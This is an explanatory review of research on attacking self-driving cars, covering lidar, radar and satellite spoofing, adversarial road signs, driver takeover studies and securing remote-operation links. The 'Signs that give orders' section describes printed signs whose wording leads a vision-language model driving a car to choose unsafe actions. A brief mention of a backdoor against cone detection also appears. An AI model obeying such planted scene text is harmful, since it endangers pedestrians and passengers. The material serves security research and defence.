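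Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting it. Some also check the spacing between pulses to recognise their own echoes, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues designed a second attack to get past fingerprinting, and it succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. The attack requires some knowledge of the lidar's scan timing. Manufacturers could use a more elaborate fingerprint, but doubling the number of pulses would double the average laser power, which could endanger people's eyes.

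The driving tests took place on a private road, and the attack assumes a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. In the tests with Autoware.ai in control, the researchers also created false objects. They describe the consequences of both attacks as serious, including a crash into a mock parked car. According to the project's website, the researchers ran the removal test at 5 km/h to avoid damage, so the result at 60 km/h doesn't show what a full driving stack would do at that speed.

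A laser can also make a car mistake its own position. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching each lidar scan with earlier scans or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated an attack on this process outdoors against three localisation algorithms, but such attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) designed false walls that also mislead the matching in cities and indoors. Their attacker uses a single roadside device and knows the vehicle's route and lidar model. They simulated the attack from 100 positions along each of three routes and also tested it in the real world.

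Such an attack needs to shift the car's estimated position only slightly. Nagata and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that an error of 0.29 metres on ordinary roads, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, may be enough for a car to leave its lane. Their own experiments measured the error in the estimated position but did not test whether a car under automated control would leave the road.

### Road signs and cars that remember them

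*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. Wang and colleagues had much less success when they reproduced three published attacks and tried them on commercial cars. They developed each attack on two publicly available detectors and tested it on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations. The attacks succeeded in 6.67% of these, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported when the attacks were transferred to a detector they hadn't been designed for.

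Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, and each worked in all three runs, so an average can mislead that car's owner. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (at 95% confidence, assuming independent runs). The 28 failures together make a generally high success rate very unlikely, but a particular pattern could still sometimes work on a particular car.

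Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is one reason for the low rate. They showed each car a normal sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. If an attack succeeds at each of n moments with probability p, and the moments are independent, the chance of hiding a sign from such a car until it passes is

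pⁿ

If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chance of hiding a sign throughout is pⁿ, which is 35% when p is 90% and n is ten. The chance of making a false sign appear is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because a single detection is enough. Even if p is only 10%, ten moments give a 65% chance. Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, approximately, to 6.6% or less once they accounted for the system's memory of detected signs.

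However, memory doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks, because the only car without it resisted them all and the car they fooled was one of those with memory. The cars' recognition software must matter a great deal too. Memory could also help explain why the 2019 attack worked, if a single misreading was enough for the car to keep the wrong speed limit.

It could also make projected images more dangerous. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment that used a projector to show false road signs to a car's cameras. A projected sign may be visible only briefly, but one second of a genuine sign was enough for three of Wang and colleagues' cars. Wang and colleagues didn't test projections, and bright daylight would make a projected sign hard to see.

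### Signs that give orders

The attack in *CHAI* is different because a person can read it. A vision-language model that chooses a car's actions can also read text in the scene and may treat it as an instruction.

Burbano and colleagues used DriveLM, which works through a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. In one scene, where pedestrians were crossing in front of a stationary car, the model correctly chose to brake, but it chose an unsafe action when the attacker's sign was in the image. The attacker must be able to query the same model and know what task it has been given, but doesn't need access to the car.

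The 81.8% success rate applies to images the researchers used to design the signs. On new images, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.9% of the time with the signs and 2.1% without them. InternVL, a smaller open model, chose it 51% of the time with the signs and 33% without them, so the signs raised its rate by only 18 percentage points.

Wording mattered more than appearance. In the tests where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, signs with carefully chosen words and plain colours succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 84%. In the robot test, the model's response stated that driving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

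An attack counted as a success if the model chose the attacker's action, though another part of the car might override that action and prevent a crash. Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models from 2024 and left training models specifically for driving to later work. Removing all text from the images would stop the attack but would also stop a car from obeying a road worker's handwritten sign. The researchers argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation, which is harder than reading it.

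### Radar and satellite positioning

Radar resists fog, but an attacker can still transmit false signals to it. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes attacks that create false objects, make real ones appear elsewhere or drown them out. The attacker usually has to imitate the radar's signal, either by knowing its settings or by observing earlier transmissions. Signals weaken with distance, and hiding an object takes a particularly strong one. Some attacks need no transmitter and instead use patterned tags that alter the reflection.

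To fake a satellite position, an attacker transmits forged signals, typically with a software-controlled radio, and gradually makes them stronger than the real ones. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes early experiments that fooled commercial civilian receivers. Zhang and colleagues say the attacker can usually control the false position only to within metres, which makes it hard to steer a car to a chosen spot. This imprecision matters less if the attacker only wants the car out of its lane, because an error of 0.29 metres may be enough.

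Cars also estimate their position from motion sensors, cameras and lidar, so a false satellite position may have little effect. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which an attack was timed for moments when the satellite signal could outweigh these other sources. The car left the road even though its software combined several sensors.

### Does fooling one sensor cause a crash?

Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors (sensor fusion). It is therefore unclear whether most of these attacks would work on a vehicle, where a camera may still detect an object that a laser has hidden from the lidar, and a tracker may filter out an error that lasts for one frame.

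Complete driving software also contains many small safeguards that researchers' simplified versions leave out. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One attack placed objects around a parked car to make a prediction model forecast that the car would drive off. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not have made a prediction for the parked car. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) had already found that simple lidar spoofing failed to make Apollo's perception software detect a fake obstacle.

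Later stages can also make an attack worse. A convincing lidar phantom is difficult to create within 5 metres of a car, because a real object there would produce a dense cluster of points. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could instead create a moving phantom farther away. The tracker would follow it, the prediction software would extend its path into the car's lane, and the planner would brake hard. They also describe repeatedly changing an object's apparent type, say from car to lorry and back. Both Apollo and Autoware use the type to match detections over time, so the changes can break the track. Zhang and colleagues tested several such attacks on a small scale, but much of this analysis relies on expert reasoning about how errors spread.

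The Autoware.ai removal test is the best physical evidence that an attack can make a whole system fail, but it has a large gap. Its description mentions one lidar and no camera, so it probably didn't show whether a second type of sensor would have prevented the failure. The best evidence that most attacks don't cause such a failure comes from the commercial sign tests, which also have a large gap. Wang and colleagues tested the sign the car displayed to the driver rather than automatic braking, and only in bright sunshine.

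Differences in how long cars keep detections in memory may account for part of the disagreement. At 60 km/h, a car takes 5.4 seconds to go from 110 to 20 metres from an object, and a lidar that scans ten times a second makes 54 scans in that time. If the attack hides the object in 96% of scans, independently each time, the lidar still detects it about twice on average. A car that kept obstacles in memory as long as it keeps signs would miss the object only about 11% of the time. Cars can't do this safely because obstacles move. Trackers usually wait for several consistent detections before accepting a new object, so two isolated ones might not be enough to prevent a collision.

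An attack's success rate against a single component helps find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure the probability of a crash. An attack that works on 80% of images could fail almost every time against a complete car, while one that works on 10% could succeed on most of the car's approaches.

### Fusion and consistency checks

A common way to combine measurements is to give more weight to the more precise ones. If a sensor's typical error is σ, its weight is proportional to 1/σ². Suppose a lidar measures a car's distance to within 0.1 metres and a radar to within 0.5 metres. The radar then gets about 4% of the weight, so an attacker who shifts its measurement by 5 metres moves the combined estimate by about 0.2 metres.

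Attackers can still defeat sensor fusion by fooling several sensors or the most influential one, though fusion makes both harder. Zhang and colleagues describe an object shaped so that both the camera and the lidar miss it. They also describe an attack on the lidar alone, which places false points where the lidar dominates the combined result.

A consistency check asks whether two sources agree. Nagata and colleagues compare the movement estimated from the lidar with that from motion sensors, which a laser can't reach. They combine the difference in direction and the difference in speed into a single score:

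D = w₁ · E_direction + w₂ · E_speed

If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the lidar position and navigates by its motion sensors until the attack ends. The check detected the errors with over 90% accuracy. The vehicle can't navigate this way for long, because errors in motion sensors build up. If the estimated heading is wrong by half a degree, a car at 50 km/h will be 0.29 metres off course after 2.4 seconds. The car may have enough time to start slowing down, but it would need another source of position to continue the journey.

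Cars could also check each other's measurements. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that compares a car's lidar scan with scans from neighbouring vehicles. It relies on attackers usually being able to target only one vehicle at a time. In CARLA simulations, the method correctly identified each type of attack tested. It would not help on an empty road, and the neighbours' messages have to be genuine.

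Defenders can also examine the raw lidar signal for signs of spoofing, although Nagata and colleagues note that most commercial lidars don't make it available. *Fog-FWL* uses the same kind of data to look for objects hidden by fog, so giving software access to it could help with both problems. But software that accepts fainter echoes in fog might also accept fainter false ones.

### Attacks in fog and rain

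Zhang and colleagues say that fog, heavy rain and snow weaken laser attacks as well as the lidar itself. The fog formula suggests that fog weakens the lidar's genuine echo more, because the echo's light crosses the fog twice and the attacker's pulse crosses it only once. With 100 metres of visibility and both the attacker and the object 60 metres away, about 17% of the attacker's light gets through, but the echo has only 2.7% of its clear-air strength. The attacker's advantage over the echo would therefore be about six times as large as in clear air. At 110 metres in dense fog with 50 metres of visibility, only about 0.14% of the attacker's light gets through, which would probably defeat a long-range attack. The attacker may do best at short range, where the weather has weakened the real echoes but the laser is still more than strong enough. These calculations need testing, because fog also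 blurs the beam and makes aiming harder.

Fog can also remove the protection that fusion gives. If it increases the lidar's error in the earlier example from 0.1 to 1 metre, the radar's weight rises from 4% to 80%. The same 5-metre false shift in the radar measurement then moves the combined estimate by 4 metres. Relying on radar in fog is correct when nobody is attacking it, but an attacker who waits for fog has to fool only the radar.

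The weather also hides attacks from consistency checks. In fog, a lidar may miss a lorry that the radar still detects, which looks much like a laser attack. A check that runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 runs will interrupt the drive about every 17 minutes. If fog makes false alarms ten times as common, they will come every 100 seconds, and the developer will have to raise the threshold, so more attacks will go undetected. RAIL's risk score has a similar weakness.

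Burbano and colleagues combined an attack with bad weather by applying a rain filter to images that already contained their signs. The rain results cover only their two drone tasks, choosing a rooftop for an emergency landing and finding a police car.

| Task | Model | Attack success without rain | With simulated rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 71.4% | 72.0% |
| Landing | InternVL | 52.2% | 62.5% |
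| Finding a car | GPT-4o | 91.0% | 80.1% |
| Finding a car | InternVL | 66.5% | 76.5% |

Rain reduced the attack's success in one case, increased it in two and made almost no difference in the fourth. The results without rain have a stated uncertainty of 6 to 11 percentage points, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Liao and colleagues' backdoor became somewhat less effective when they added simulated rain to photographs of cones. In both experiments, software drew the rain on finished images, so neither tested a wet lens or a second sensor that the weather had also degraded.

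## Studies of drivers and remote operators under bad conditions and attack

In a car with Level 3 automation, the driver may read or watch a film but must take control when asked. The car makes this takeover request, usually with a sound and a dashboard message, when it is about to leave its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) lists poor weather, roadworks, tunnels and night-time among the conditions that trigger a request. The car therefore tends to hand over control when driving is also hardest for the person.

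### Takeovers in fog, snow and rain

Takeover time is the time from the request to take over until the driver clearly steers or uses a pedal. A common threshold is turning the wheel 2 degrees or moving a pedal 10%. Fast takeovers can still be dangerous, so researchers also measure takeover quality, such as how sharply the driver swerves and how close the car comes to a collision.

Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*, tested 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 and 39 drivers aged 60 to 81 in a simulator. The drivers read aloud from a tablet while the car drove itself for a minute. The car then detected a stationary car in its lane and gave 20 seconds' warning. Each driver did this in clear weather, rain, snow and fog, either on a city road at 30 mph or on a motorway at 60 mph.

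Takeovers were slower and worse in bad weather, especially snow and fog. In those two conditions, drivers on average changed lanes more sharply and passed much closer to a stationary car. Age also affected takeover time and quality.

Twenty seconds is a long warning, but in fog the drivers couldn't see the obstacle for most of that time. If the driver didn't slow down, the time the obstacle was in view equals the visibility distance divided by the car's speed.

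| Weather | Visibility | Obstacle in view at 30 mph | Obstacle in view at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 m | 20 s | 20 s |
| Rain | 400 m | 20 s | 14.9 s |
| Snow | 200 m | 14.9 s | 7.5 s |
| Fog | 100 m | 7.5 s | 3.7 s |

At 60 mph in fog, a driver who reacts 1.5 seconds after the obstacle appears and then brakes hard needs about 92 of the 100 metres to stop. Real snow would be worse than the simulated kind, because the simulator couldn't make the road slippery. The simulated car detected the obstacle from 536 metres away in all weather conditions. A real car's sensors probably couldn't do that in thick fog, so its driver would get less warning. But a well-designed automated car would slow down in fog, and this one did not.

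Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, found that fog had almost no effect. Thirty drivers watched videos while a simulated car followed another at 80 km/h. When the takeover request came, the car ahead either kept its speed or braked. Drivers took an average of 3.10 seconds to press the takeover button in clear weather and 3.15 in fog. They then took 4.07 seconds to steer or use a pedal in clear weather and 3.71 in fog. Neither difference was statistically significant.

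The likely explanation, which Peng and colleagues also give, is that the fog was too thin. Visibility was 140 metres and the car ahead was at most 89 metres away, so drivers could still see its brake lights. When the car ahead braked moderately from a longer distance, more drivers accelerated in fog than in clear weather. The researchers suggest that these drivers misjudged the gap, but the effect of visibility on drivers' responses fell just short of significance.

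Rain may have a smaller effect. *Context-Sensitive Auditory Takeover Warning Under Weather and Scenario Demands* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of 40 women, found that the weather affected how difficult the takeover felt more than it affected the main measures of driving and safety. Together, these results suggest that weather matters most when it hides the thing the driver has to avoid. If so, a warning that names the hazard and its distance might help more than a louder one.

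Studies on real roads are rarer. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A hidden driver drove the car, and an experimenter triggered the takeover requests. The assessors were free to look away in traffic jams but generally kept watching the road. Ordinary drivers who have used such a system for months may be less careful.

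Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite a road study in which it took at least 15 seconds for drivers to be watching the road ahead as much as they do in manual driving. A car at 60 mph travels about 400 metres in that time. A driver can therefore have both hands on the wheel within a few seconds and still know little about the surrounding traffic.

### When the car appears to be hacked

All these drivers received a request, so they knew they had to act. An attack may come without a request, and the driver then has to decide whether anything is wrong.

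Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, studied 38 people in a moving simulator, one of whom dropped out with simulator sickness. The participants did a word-search puzzle while the car drove itself on a motorway. In one drive, the turn signals silently failed during an overtaking manoeuvre. In another, the car's touchscreen displayed a ransomware message that addressed the participant by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. The car kept driving normally.

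Six drivers took control after the silent failure, nine after the ransomware appeared, and none in a normal drive. The abstract reports that drivers took over more often after the ransomware, but the difference between six and nine was not statistically significant. The effect was clearer on the puzzle, which 24 participants went back to after the ransomware and 32 after the silent failure. One driver took over and crashed about four seconds after the ransomware appeared.

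The drivers who didn't intervene made the safer choice, but they couldn't have known this at the time, because an attacker who can take over the touchscreen might also have reached the steering. The best response depends on how much of the car the attacker controls, and the driver can't see that. A car that could reliably show which of its systems were still working would help, provided that the attacker couldn't alter that display.

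The drivers who took over also moved the steering wheel much more than the automation did. Payre and colleagues describe this as compromised control, but some of the movement may have been deliberate, for example if a driver changed lanes to leave the motorway.

In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (Parker, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 drove a simulated car manually and faced three attacks. First they heard false sirens, then two false warning lights came on, and finally the car repeatedly changed lanes by itself. A quarter of the drivers had about ten minutes of training beforehand, a quarter received warnings during the attacks, a quarter had both and a quarter had neither.

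Training multiplied the odds of pulling over by about 6.6, and training with warnings multiplied them by about 52. With only eight drivers in each group, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to several hundred. Drivers looked at the warnings but didn't necessarily act on them, perhaps partly because each warning came about five seconds after the attack began. At the 35 mph speed limit, the car would travel 78 metres in that time.

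The training may only have taught people to pull over whenever something odd happened. Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, partly addressed this problem by giving the comparison group a placebo course. Drivers who had the real training looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily. This is better evidence that training can help drivers understand an attack as well as make them more cautious.

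### False alarms and trust

Pulling over is a good response to a car that changes lanes by itself, but it is also what an attacker might want. Parker and colleagues' trained drivers were more likely to pull over in all three scenarios, including the one with false sirens. Some stopped until the sirens ended, then drove on and stopped again when the sirens restarted. An attacker who controlled only the loudspeakers could therefore stop these drivers repeatedly. On a motorway in fog, stopping on the hard shoulder could be more dangerous than ignoring the sound.

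The repeated stops also suggest that one false alarm didn't teach these drivers to ignore the next. Many false alarms might teach them to. If a car issues one genuine warning every 1,000 hours and one false warning every 100 hours, ten out of eleven warnings are false. If fog makes false warnings ten times as common and genuine ones no more common, 100 out of 101 warnings in fog are false. Responding to each one would still be sensible, because looking up takes almost no effort and a crash can do great harm. But a driver who has looked up for ten false warnings may well respond more slowly to the next warning.

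Parker and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this happens. Every driver encountered the sirens and warning lights before the dangerous lane changes, so measuring the effect of false alarms would require another group that faced the lane changes first. The urgency of the warning matters too. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, drivers found the most urgent sounds the most helpful but preferred moderately urgent ones overall. Frequent false alarms would probably annoy them more if the sound were urgent.

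Passengers' trust can fall after an attack even when nobody is hurt. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people three rides in a simulated robotaxi. One ride was normal, one included an unexplained change of route, and one included a ransomware message demanding payment to continue. Passengers rated each ride on scales from 1 to 5.

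| Average rating | Normal ride | Route change | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Feeling of safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Willingness to use the service again | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Trust fell after both attacks, with no significant difference between the two. (The paper gives two different test statistics for trust, but either would be highly significant.) In Payre and colleagues' experiment, though, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the normal drive and the drives with failures. This may be partly because their participants could take control at any time, while the robotaxi passengers couldn't drive.

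Bad weather can confound such results. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used videos of automated cars that either handled a situation or failed. The researchers added fog and snow to the failure videos but put bad weather in only three of the others. They told participants that failures could happen in any weather, but some of the distrust after a failure could still have come from the weather.

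Lower trust is appropriate when a car has been hacked. But drivers can also misjudge the car: they might distrust a sound car after a harmless fault and take over driving in fog, or go back to a puzzle while a serious attack continues. Researchers can't distinguish these mistakes from reasonable caution using trust ratings alone, so they also need to record what the driver did and whether it helped.

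### Participants know that something will happen

Drivers face emergencies far more often in experiments than in ordinary driving. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant practised for ten minutes and then faced nine takeover requests, each at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after automated driving began. Participants could not predict the exact second, but they would soon learn that they never had to wait longer than a minute. If a real car made a request once every two hours, its driver would face requests 160 times less often.

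*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) reports that some participants could roughly predict when a takeover would occur, even after longer stretches of automated driving, and says that real reactions would probably be slower than those measured. However, an on-road study cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues found faster responses than in simulators. Both could be right, because real danger may make people react faster on the road, but participants still know that they are in an experiment. An on-road test therefore doesn't show how quickly an unsuspecting driver would respond after a long, uneventful journey.

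The simulation also affects behaviour. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* notes that drivers may underestimate their speed in a virtual environment. Comparisons within one simulator, such as fog against clear weather, are usually more reliable than absolute takeover times.

Studies of attacks have a further problem, because participants who know the topic will look for attacks. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), 30 airline pilots flew a simulator knowing that the study was about cyber-attacks, but not which attacks would come or when. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) handled this better by hiding its purpose. The researchers told 60 licensed drivers that they were rating driving videos in different weather, when the real aim was to learn whether people would notice shadows designed to confuse a lane detector. They excluded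 anyone who guessed this beforehand. However, the participants only watched videos, and a strange shadow is easier to notice when someone has no other task.

### Remote driving with delayed video

A remote driver sees the road as it was when the camera recorded it, and each steering or braking command takes time to reach the car. At 50 km/h, a total delay of 0.3 seconds means the car travels about 4.2 metres before it can respond.

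That distance can matter a great deal in an emergency. A driver in the car who takes one second to react and brakes at 6.9 metres per second squared stops from 50 km/h in about 28 metres. If a remote driver reacts and brakes equally well, but with a 0.3-second delay, the car would still be travelling at about 27 km/h after 28 metres.

Delay also makes steering less stable. The operator sees that the car is left of centre and steers right, but by the time the correction appears on the screen, the car may already be too far right. A simple model describes the car's distance y from the centre of the lane:

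rate of change of y = −k · y(t − T)

Here T is the total delay, including the operator's reaction time, and k measures how strongly the operator corrects. If k · T is below about 0.37, the car returns to the centre without overshooting. If k · T is above about 1.57, each swing is wider than the last.

If the operator always points the car back towards the centre at the same angle for a given error, k rises in proportion to speed. Suppose the operator's reaction time is 0.5 seconds and the car steers smoothly at 50 km/h. Adding a network delay of 0.3 seconds raises T to 0.8 seconds, so the car has to slow to about 31 km/h to steer as smoothly as before. Real operators look ahead and can learn to correct more gently, so they may do better than this. An irregular delay is harder to learn than a constant one.

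Lost frames have a similar effect. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a vehicle travels less than half a metre per frame, but losing ten frames in a row hides 4.6 metres of travel. An operator can easily notice a frozen picture when buildings and trees should be moving past, but may take longer in thick fog, where one grey frame looks much like the next. A running clock in each frame would make a freeze more obvious.

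Poor video makes small objects harder to recognise. If a camera with a 90-degree view produces an image 1,280 pixels wide, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres ahead is about six pixels wide. Halving the resolution to save bandwidth reduces that to about three. Fog that limits visibility to 100 metres also reduces the pedestrian's contrast to about 22% of its clear-air value. Video compression tends to discard faint detail first, and that includes a pedestrian in fog.

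These calculations show why remote driving should be slower in fog and over a poor connection. How much slower depends on the operator and the equipment, so a developer would need to measure this with trained operators at the actual control station.

### Remote assistance and wrong advice

A delay of 0.3 seconds matters much less in remote assistance, since the operator only gives advice and a stationary car can usually wait for it. The danger is that the operator gives the wrong advice because the picture is old, unclear or false.

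Suppose a car stops behind a parked lorry and requests a remote operator's approval to pull out. If the operator's picture is five seconds old, a cyclist riding at 15 km/h has moved about 21 metres since the camera recorded it. The operator may see an empty lane and approve the manoeuvre. This is harmless if the car detects the cyclist and stays stopped, so the car should be able to reject advice that conflicts with its sensor data.

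That safeguard is difficult to apply when the car has requested help because its sensor data may be unreliable. In fog, the radar may detect a lorry that the camera can't see. An operator who sees only grey on the video may assume the radar is wrong and tell the car to continue. An attacker who altered the video could cause the same mistake in clear weather, which is one reason to protect the remote link.

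A better display could show the operator the radar detection and the age of the video, and warn that the camera's range is too short to answer the question. The operator should also be able to answer "I can't tell" without pressure to get the car moving, particularly when many vehicles need help at once, because advice based on a guess is worse than a delay if the car can wait safely.

### How a driver monitoring system infers attention

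A driver monitoring system usually has a small camera facing the driver and lamps that emit near-infrared light, which people can't see. The software finds the eyes and other facial features, then estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing. It classifies each glance by its target, such as the road, a mirror or a phone. If the driver looks away from the road for too long, the system warns them. It can also detect drowsiness from how often the eyes close and for how long. Some cars instead check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, which is weak evidence of where the driver is looking.

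Like lidar, an infrared driver-monitoring system supplies its own light, so low sun can be a bigger problem than darkness. Many sunglasses let infrared through, but some block or reflect it. With those, the system can estimate only the direction of the head, so it can miss a driver who looks down at a phone while hardly moving the head. A mask hides the mouth and some of the features the software uses to locate the face, and a scarf or a low hat may also hide the eyes.

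An average accuracy figure can hide these failures. Suppose a system classifies attention correctly 98% of the time when the eyes are visible and 70% of the time behind infrared-blocking sunglasses. If drivers wear such glasses 5% of the time, its overall accuracy is still 96.6%. Developers should report accuracy separately for sunglasses, low light and covered faces, and in each case show how often the system misses a distracted driver, which removes the fallback, and how often it warns an attentive one, which adds to the false alarms.

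Even a perfect gaze estimate doesn't measure understanding. A driver staring into thick fog may see nothing useful, and a tired driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else. Researchers can get closer to measuring attention by recording electrical activity in the brain, as *Mind the road* did during hour-long simulated night drives, but scalp electrodes are hardly practical for everyday driving. Drivers can also deceive monitoring systems, so a car should never continue in dangerous conditions solely because its system judges the driver attentive.

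### When fog or an attack misleads both

People are most useful as a fallback when the scene is visible but the system interprets it wrongly, and they do much worse when the information itself is missing. If a laser hides a car from the lidar, as in Sato and colleagues' experiments, an attentive driver can still see the car through the windscreen. If a planted instruction on a roadside sign misleads a vision-language model into driving at pedestrians, a person will probably realise that the instruction should not be followed.

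| Problem | Attentive driver in the car | Remote operator using the camera feed |
|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | May see little more than the camera does | Sees the same grey image as the camera |
| Low sun | May be dazzled too, but can use a visor | May see only a white patch |
| Dirt on the camera | Can see the road normally | Loses the same part of the view as the machine |
| Laser hides a car from the lidar | Can see the car in clear air | Can see it if the video is clear |
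| False video feed | Can see the road normally | Sees the attacker's picture |

The driver also has to be watching the road. In Sato and colleagues' test at 60 km/h, the attack worked until the car was 20 metres from the object, which leaves 1.2 seconds to react. Drivers in Peng and colleagues' experiment took about three seconds just to press a button after an audible request. A car under attack may not issue a request, because its software detects nothing wrong. A Level 3 driver who is watching a film is therefore a poor defence against such an attack, even in good weather.

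Fog makes a car and its driver more likely to fail at the same time, as it does with two sensors. Suppose each misses an oncoming lorry in 1% of clear approaches and 20% of foggy ones, and that 5% of approaches are foggy. Each then misses about 2% of lorries overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same lorry about 4 times in 10,000 approaches. Because fog impairs both, they would instead both miss it about 21 times, 20 of them in fog. This calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent within each type of weather, which is optimistic if one thick patch of fog hides the lorry from both.

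Vempaty and colleagues proposed measuring safety with the person included. A developer could do this by multiplying the chances that the person notices the problem, chooses the right response and carries it out in time. If each chance is 80%, given that the previous step succeeded, the person prevents the crash only about 51% of the time. Fog can reduce all three chances at once.

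## Securing the connection between vehicle and remote operator

Even a remote operator who responds correctly to a problem can't help if an attacker controls the connection. In session hijacking, an attacker takes over a session after the vehicle and operator have verified each other's identity, and so doesn't need a password. Many computer systems check a user's identity once and then recognise the user by a token, a short piece of data sent with each message. Anyone who copies the token can act as that user until the session ends.

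In remote driving, someone who hijacks the connection could steer the car. In remote assistance, they could send the car bad advice or show the operator false video so that the operator gives bad advice.

Emami and colleagues discuss securing the connection between the vehicle and its remote operator in one paragraph. They recommend encryption, two-way authentication, and key agreement based on Ring Learning with Errors (RLWE), a mathematical problem that quantum computers probably can't solve. They don't specify a protocol or report any measurements.

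### A secure session, step by step

| Step | What happens | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The vehicle contacts the control centre and refuses incoming calls | An attacker calls vehicles while posing as the control centre |
| Identity | Each end uses its private key to sign a new random number from the other | An attacker without a private key poses as the vehicle or the workstation |
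| Key agreement | Both ends agree a new secret key and sign the values they exchanged | An attacker in the middle agrees a separate key with each end |
| Messages | The sender encrypts each message and adds a code calculated from the message and the key | An attacker reads the video, changes it or inserts a command |
| Freshness | The receiver rejects repeated message numbers and messages that are too old | An attacker replays an old command or delays a genuine one |
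| Fallback | The vehicle seeks a minimal risk condition if it needs the link and valid messages stop | An attacker cuts the link and leaves a moving car with no one in control |

The rule that only the vehicle can open a session comes from an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *Answering the Inherent Cyber-Challenges of Teleoperation*. The code on each message stops a hijacker who has copied a token, because generating the code requires a key he doesn't have. These codes are typically 128 bits long, so a random guess has about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of being right.

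The vehicle and the control centre must each authenticate the other. On most websites, only the site proves its identity cryptographically. If only the control centre did so here, an attacker could pose as a vehicle and send the operator false video. The workstation's private key identifies the machine rather than the person using it, so operators also need their own login, preferably with a physical security key.

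Message numbers alone don't protect against delayed commands. If an attacker holds back an operator's approval to pull out, it is still the next message in the sequence when it arrives, but the lane may no longer be clear. The vehicle could compare the message's timestamp with its own clock, but a false satellite signal could shift that clock if the vehicle sets it by satellite. It is safer for the operator's software to include in each command the number of the latest video frame shown to the operator. If the command refers to frame 9,000 and the vehicle has just recorded frame 9,150 at 30 frames a second, the operator's decision was based on a picture that is now five seconds old.

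How long a command should remain valid depends on the command. A steering command is useless after a fraction of a second, but an order to stop may still be worth obeying if it arrives late. Advice to a stationary car may remain valid for several seconds if the car checks the road again before moving.

### Ring Learning with Errors

RLWE hides a secret by adding small errors to an equation:

b = a·s + e

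Here a is a public random value, s is a secret made of small numbers, and e is a small random error. Without e, anyone who knew a and b could calculate s.

A toy version with single numbers shows how two parties can use this to share a secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The vehicle picks a = 37, s = 2 and e = 1, and sends a and b = 75 to the workstation. The workstation picks its own small secret, 3, and two small errors, −1 and 1. To send one secret bit, it returns two numbers:

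u = 3·37 − 1, which leaves 9

v = 3·75 + 1 + 50·bit, which leaves 24 if the bit is 0 and 74 if it is 1

The vehicle calculates v − s·u. The large terms cancel, leaving 6 if the bit is 0 and 56 if it is 1. Since 6 is close to 0 and 56 is close to 50, the vehicle can tell which bit the workstation sent. An eavesdropper who doesn't know s can't cancel the large terms.

With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could try every s. In RLWE, each letter stands for a polynomial, in effect a list of hundreds of numbers, and multiplying two polynomials mixes the numbers from both lists.

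The key agreement in common use today relies on a problem with an exact repeating pattern that a large quantum computer could find. The errors in RLWE seem to remove any such pattern. The best known attacks search a high-dimensional grid for unusually short distances between points, and known quantum methods speed up this search only modestly. Nobody has proved that a better attack is impossible.

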